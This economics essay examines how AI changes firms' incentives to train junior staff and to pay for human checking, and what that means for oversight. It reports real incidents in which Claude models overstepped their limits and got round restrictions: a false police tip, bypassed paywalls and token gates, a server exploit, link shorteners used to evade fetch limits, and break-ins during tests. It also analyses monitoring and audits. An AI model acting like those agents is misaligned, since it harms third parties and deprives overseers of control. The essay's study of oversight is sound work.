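Firms used to train juniors partly because juniors did useful work while they learned. Catalini and colleagues describe a shift from earning while learning to paying to practise. Suppose law firms A and B compete for staff, and Firm A trains a junior for a year. Supervising her and paying her what she could earn elsewhere costs $80,000. Once trained, she is worth $120,000 more to either firm over the following years. Competition between the firms raises her pay by $110,000, which leaves $10,000 for whichever firm employs her.

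| Illustrative figures | Junior's drafts are useful | AI does the drafting |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of training | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Value of the junior's drafts | $75,000 | $0 |
| Firm A's result if she stays | +$5,000 | −$70,000 |
| Firm A's result if she moves to Firm B | −$5,000 | −$80,000 |
| Firm B's result if she moves there | +$10,000 | +$10,000 |
| Total gain, including her higher pay | +$115,000 | +$40,000 |

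Firm A roughly broke even on training a junior when her drafts were useful. Once AI does the drafting, Firm A loses money whether she stays or leaves, and each firm would rather hire someone the other has trained. If both firms reason this way, neither trains anyone, although training would still create $40,000 more value than it costs.

Firm A could make her repay the cost if she left, but it would still lose $70,000 if she stayed at the higher wage. A regulator could require every firm to train a certain number of people, much as aviation rules make every airline pay for pilots' practice. Firms would then probably pass the cost on to clients.

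The junior could also pay for the training herself, since most of the gain goes to her. She would spend $80,000 to earn $110,000 more, if she could borrow the money and clients still wanted human checkers when she finished. If AI might make the skill worthless by then, she should pay only if she thinks the skill has more than a 73% chance of keeping its value.

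## Does paid human checking also keep AI under oversight?

Firms pay people to check AI work mainly to avoid their own losses. Many people who want a human in the loop also expect checkers to protect the public from bad work and to notice when an AI system does something it should not. Oversight in this sense covers harm to third parties and misconduct that is rare or hidden.

We can see the difference by applying the value-of-a-check formula twice, once with the firm's loss and once with the loss to everyone. Suppose the contracts in the earlier example, where one draft in fifty is wrong, are for hospital supplies. A faulty contract costs the firm $1,000 and costs patients, who have no claim against the firm, another $4,000.

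| Illustrative figures, per check | For the firm | For society, including the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Loss prevented, p·d·L | $12.00 | $60.00 |
| Good work spoiled, (1 − p)·f·R | −$9.80 | −$9.80 |
| Cost of the check, c | −$30.00 | −$30.00 |
| Value of the check | −$27.80 | +$20.20 |

The firm skips the check, although society would gain from it. On 1,000 contracts a month, skipping it saves the firm $27,800 and costs patients $48,000, a cost to outsiders that economists call an externality. The firm has no reason to count the patients' loss, so a better-trained checker would help only if she made the check worth buying for the firm.

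### Does the market punish bad AI?

Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push firms into skipping human checks on AI work. They call the result a "Trojan Horse" externality, in which AI agents use real resources to produce work that scores well on whatever firms measure but is not what people wanted. Recorded output rises while hidden faults accumulate.

The argument assumes that firms escape part of the cost of bad work, and that alignment (the match between an AI system's behaviour and human intentions) decays unless people keep correcting the system. The second assumption is more doubtful. If AI systems became more reliable without human correction, it would often be sensible to leave their work unchecked. In the hospital example, even society as a whole is better off without the check once fewer than about 1.3% of drafts are wrong.

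A paper from November 2026 asks whether prices could restrain AI systems without anyone checking them. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms that each hand computing capacity A to an AI agent. The agent spends part of it, b, on an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without solving the problem the test was for. It chooses b to maximise

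m · Π(A − b) + ψ · ln(1 + b/b₀)

The first term is the firm's profit Π from the remaining capacity, multiplied by m, the share of income that people can expect to keep. The second is the agent's reward for the unauthorised task. A larger ψ means a more misaligned agent, and b₀ sets how quickly the reward from further diversion declines. The owner knows what the agent wants but cannot enforce how it uses the capacity.

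Price changes then limit how much capacity the agents divert. If agents everywhere divert more, firms have less use for workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to do more of it, since they care somewhat about profit.

The risk of a shared disaster works against this. Pinter assumes that total diversion X raises the probability of such a disaster, q = 1 − e^(−ξX), where ξ measures how sensitive the risk is to diversion. The disaster destroys firms' income but doesn't affect the agents' test scores. As it becomes more likely, useful work becomes less attractive to the agents, so they divert even more. In one of Pinter's numerical examples, where a shared disaster wipes out 99% of output, the same economy can settle in either of two states. The last two columns follow from that example's settings.

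| State of the economy | Capacity diverted | Chance of a common loss | Average income left for people (100 = no diversion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low diversion | 3% | 14% | 86 |
| High diversion | 87% | 99% | 1.5 |

A third equilibrium, at 35%, is unstable. Pinter chose these numbers to show that both outcomes are possible. Pinter also asked leading language models for realistic values, and their central answers gave a single outcome with fairly low diversion. This is weak evidence, because nobody has measured how much these agents care about profit or how diversion affects the risk.

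Each firm in the model is too small to affect the common risk, so it ignores its own contribution. Firms can therefore install too much AI capacity, though in a version with two industries they can also install too little in one. Verification has a similar problem. If every firm pays for more of it, agents do more useful work, firms compete for workers, wages rise, and useful AI work becomes less profitable. This undoes part of the benefit, so people do not necessarily end up better off. But people could gain if all firms together moved a little spending from AI capacity to verification.

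Catalini and colleagues argue that competition pushes firms towards unchecked AI, while Pinter finds that it also pushes them away from it. This second effect depends on misconduct using capacity that the firm would miss. An agent that does harm by filling in a web form uses hardly any capacity, so no change in wages would discourage that misconduct.

### What finished work leaves out

In July 2026 an AI model did harm in this way. Anthropic was running a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On July 18 the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the form as someone who might know something about a case. The police later found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

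Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on September 28, and told the police, who had not known about it, on October 7. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police called the delay "unacceptable". The test had no customer who might have complained, so normal business would not have exposed the mistake.

The tip was one of several incidents that Anthropic disclosed on October 9. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got round restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its page-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic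 judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than security incidents it had reported earlier. It has turned off internet access in its internal tests until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

Suppose a client asks for a sales figure and an AI agent gets it by bypassing a paywall. A checker who compares the figure with its source will find it correct. She would catch the misconduct only by reading the record of the agent's actions.

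A product check can even favour this kind of misconduct. Anthropic describes most of the incidents as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not complete a task as given. A reviewer who sees only the results will prefer an agent that does this and finishes the job over one that stops at the restriction and leaves the job unfinished. If her ratings also train the model, they may encourage it to work around restrictions again.

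### Reading the record

Reading records is a different job from reading contracts, and there is far more to read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but the tests were mistakenly connected to the real internet.

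Anthropic found the first three cases by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts, the stored records of what the models did. That search left out a set of transcripts, which Anthropic noticed in August while assembling records to share with METR. They contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four cases and no others as serious.

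At one minute each, human review of the 481 million transcripts would have taken about eight million hours, or a year's work for 4,000 people. Even the 9.2 million transcripts would have taken 77 people a year. No firm would pay for that to find four incidents. The machine review also has a weakness, because Claude was looking for misconduct by Claude and may share the blind spots of the model it was checking.

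An example with invented figures shows why it matters what people check. An AI agent does something seriously wrong in one job out of 10,000. Each such case costs society $1 million and costs the firm that runs the agent $10,000. Reading the finished work reveals 5% of these cases, and reading the record reveals 60%. Either check costs $30, and the table ignores false alarms.

| What the checker reads | Loss prevented for the firm, per job | Loss prevented for society, per job | Cost per job |
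|---|---|---|---|
| Finished work | $0.05 | $5 | $30 |
| Record of what the agent did | $0.60 | $60 | $30 |

Society would pay someone to read the record, but the firm would not. Neither would pay someone to look for misconduct by reading the finished work, no matter how good she was at judging contracts.

Screening records with software first can make oversight affordable for a firm, but it leaves people only about one record in fifty to read. Anthropic's first scan set aside about 98% of the transcripts. If a free scan did the same here without missing any misconduct, reading the remaining records would cost about 57 cents per job, slightly less than the 60 cents the firm saves. If the scan missed one case in twenty, the firm's gain would disappear.

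An outsider can look for things that the firm doesn't want to find, provided the firm gives access. METR staff reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report under quite restrictive terms (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They expect different terms in future. Access to raw records seems worth having, since Anthropic discovered that transcripts were missing just by preparing the records for someone else to read.

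### When the law asks for a person

Where firms have too little reason to check, a law can require it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act provides that people must oversee high-risk AI systems and be able to monitor them and to detect and deal with anomalies. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, points out that such rules assume reviewers have the capacity to examine what they approve. Naito writes the condition as

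V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of items, L is the time a proper review of each one takes, and C is the reviewers' available time. When the left side exceeds the right, reviewers must skip items or hurry, and they catch a smaller share of errors.

Managers may not notice when checking gets worse. Suppose a patent office receives 10,000 applications a year, 2% contain a serious error, and examiners catch 60% of the errors. They find 120 and miss 80. Then AI doubles the number of applications while the staff stays the same. With half the time for each application, the examiners catch only 30% of the errors. They still find 120, but now they miss 280. An office that judges its reviews by the number of errors found would see no change.

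If the total load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers gives only 2.6 more years before the load exceeds their capacity. Naito therefore wants institutions to limit the load they accept, measured by things anyone can count, such as the claims in a patent application. In a simulation, this delayed overload by a median of three years more than strengthening review alone. Naito assumed the ranges for the simulation rather than estimating them, and the argument does not apply if better tools let reviewers' capacity grow as fast as the load. It also does not apply to a hospital where a fixed staff uses AI for diagnosis, because the number of cases there depends on the number of patients.

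Green found that people largely cannot do what 41 government oversight policies require of them. This finding and the experiments on automation bias suggest that lack of time is not the only obstacle to oversight.

### Paying for a signature

A rule requiring a signature can create work for people who add no accuracy. In the earlier hospital contract example, the firm might pay a $50 fine for any contract that no lawyer has signed. A lawyer could check the contract properly for $30, or sign it unread for $2 of her time.

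| Illustrative figures, per contract | Value to the firm | Value to society |
|---|---|---|
| No signature | −$50.00 | $0 |
| Signature without reading | −$2.00 | −$2.00 |
| Proper check and signature | −$27.80 | +$20.20 |

The fine costs society nothing because the state receives what the firm pays. The firm will buy the unread signature, which satisfies the rule and pays a lawyer but makes no patient safer. Making the firm pay the full $5,000 loss from each faulty contract would work better, because the proper check would then be worth $20.20 to the firm as well.

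A signature can also shift blame onto the person who signs. Naito cites Madeleine Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone", named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, in which a person in the loop takes responsibility for an automated system's failure without having had real control over it. Radiologists could end up in this position. In the breast screening experiment by Taib and colleagues, the AI's marks made readers more likely to miss the cancers it had left unmarked. If a hospital chooses the software and sets the pace, then blames a radiologist for a missed cancer, it is holding her responsible for an error that its own arrangements made more likely. The hospital also has less reason to improve those arrangements if she bears the loss instead.

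Personal responsibility does have an effect when a careless check is easy to expose. Court sanctions for invented citations have led lawyers to check that the cases they cite exist, because a judge can do the same in a few minutes. Sanctions give a lawyer much less reason to check whether a real case supports her argument, or whether a contract clause will hold up in a dispute ten years from now, because she is much less likely to be caught.

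Full liability also has a limit, because a firm cannot pay more than it has. Suppose the agent that causes $1 million of harm in one job out of 10,000 is run by a firm with assets of $100,000. Reading the records would protect at most $6 of the firm's own money per job, so the firm will not spend $30 on it. Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive. Before its own costs and profit, an insurer that covers the whole loss would need about $100 per job without checks and $40 with them. If it passed on the difference, the firm would spend $30 on checks to save $60 in premiums.

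The insurer has to know which firms really check. If it gives the discount for a signature, it will attract firms that sign without reading, and it will take a long time to notice the mistake from its claims. A firm with 1,000 jobs a month would cause a claim about once in 10 months without checks and once in 25 months with them. Catalini and colleagues want liability rules that make firms bear the cost of rare disasters. If firms insure against that liability, somebody still has to measure the quality of the checks.

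### Can a rule require a good check?

A regulator could require firms to measure and report the share of errors their reviewers catch, instead of requiring a signature. Firms would measure this by planting errors, as Margondai and colleagues suggest, and a reviewer who signs without reading would fail within weeks. To test oversight of conduct, firms could plant records in which an agent appears to have dodged a fee or submitted a false form.

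Human checking can keep AI under oversight only if people agree on what counts as an error. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that general-purpose AI has removed that agreement. They write about British policing, where older tools did one job each. A face-matching system is right or wrong, and its developers have to measure how often in order to build it. A language model's summary of a witness statement can mislead by what it leaves out, even if every sentence is true. They conclude that human oversight rests on assumptions that no longer hold, and call for police forces to stop operational use of general-purpose AI until an independent national body has evidence that it is safe.

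No single figure can describe the accuracy of a model that will attempt any task. But a police force that uses the model only to summarise witness statements can list the details that matter most, such as an alibi, and deliberately leave some of them out of summaries that officers check. This would measure how well officers catch omissions of that kind. It would not cover a fault that nobody had thought of, which is a good reason to have the independent body as well.

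Reviewers also need time. Naito cites research on patent examiners who had fewer hours for each application after they were promoted. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less often valid. A rule could set a minimum time per item, but a firm might comply by leaving the document open on a screen. Tying the time to the share of faults reviewers catch would be harder to evade. Reviewers also need the authority to stop the work, since finding a fault doesn't prevent anything by itself.

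Auditing a sample of approved work is a cheaper way to test reviewers, as long as errors are common. If one draft in ten is wrong, a careful auditor who rereads 200 drafts approved by a reviewer who approves everything should find about 20 faulty ones, compared with about 9 for a reviewer who catches 60% of errors. If one draft in fifty is wrong, the auditor should find about 4 and 2, which are too close to tell the reviewers apart.

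Random audits are nearly useless for finding rare misconduct. If misconduct occurs in one job out of 10,000 and auditors recognise it 60% of the time, they would have to read about 50,000 records for a 95% chance of finding at least one case. At $30 per record, that would cost $1.5 million. Auditors need software to pick out which records to check, and a way to find out what the software misses.

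### What oversight gets from commercial checking

Paid checking gives oversight some of what it needs. People who review contracts or code for a living know what normal work looks like, and a regulator could hire them. Firms that check their own AI systems also keep records and build tools for searching them. The January break-in came to light seven months late, but without stored transcripts it might never have been discovered. The tiered approval that Anthropic and Meta use for code shows that a firm can require a person to approve the riskiest changes and leave the rest to machines.

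Firms decide how much human checking to pay for based on the errors they can see. As those errors become rare, firms cut back on checking, and they also lose whatever misconduct the checkers happened to notice. Misconduct may not become rarer at the same rate. A more capable agent may make fewer mistakes in a contract and also be better at getting around a restriction.

That is not a good argument for paying firms to keep all their checkers. In the examples above, reading finished work prevents $5 of harm from misconduct per job, while the check on contracts loses the firm $27.80 at the lower error rate. A subsidy large enough to bring the check back would cost more than five times the harm from misconduct it prevented. The subsidy could still be worthwhile for hospital contracts, where the faulty work itself hurts outsiders. But the same $30 guards against misconduct far better if it pays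 someone to read the record. The firm's own saving of 60 cents will not cover that unless screening becomes almost perfect, so the money has to come from liability, insurance or a public budget.
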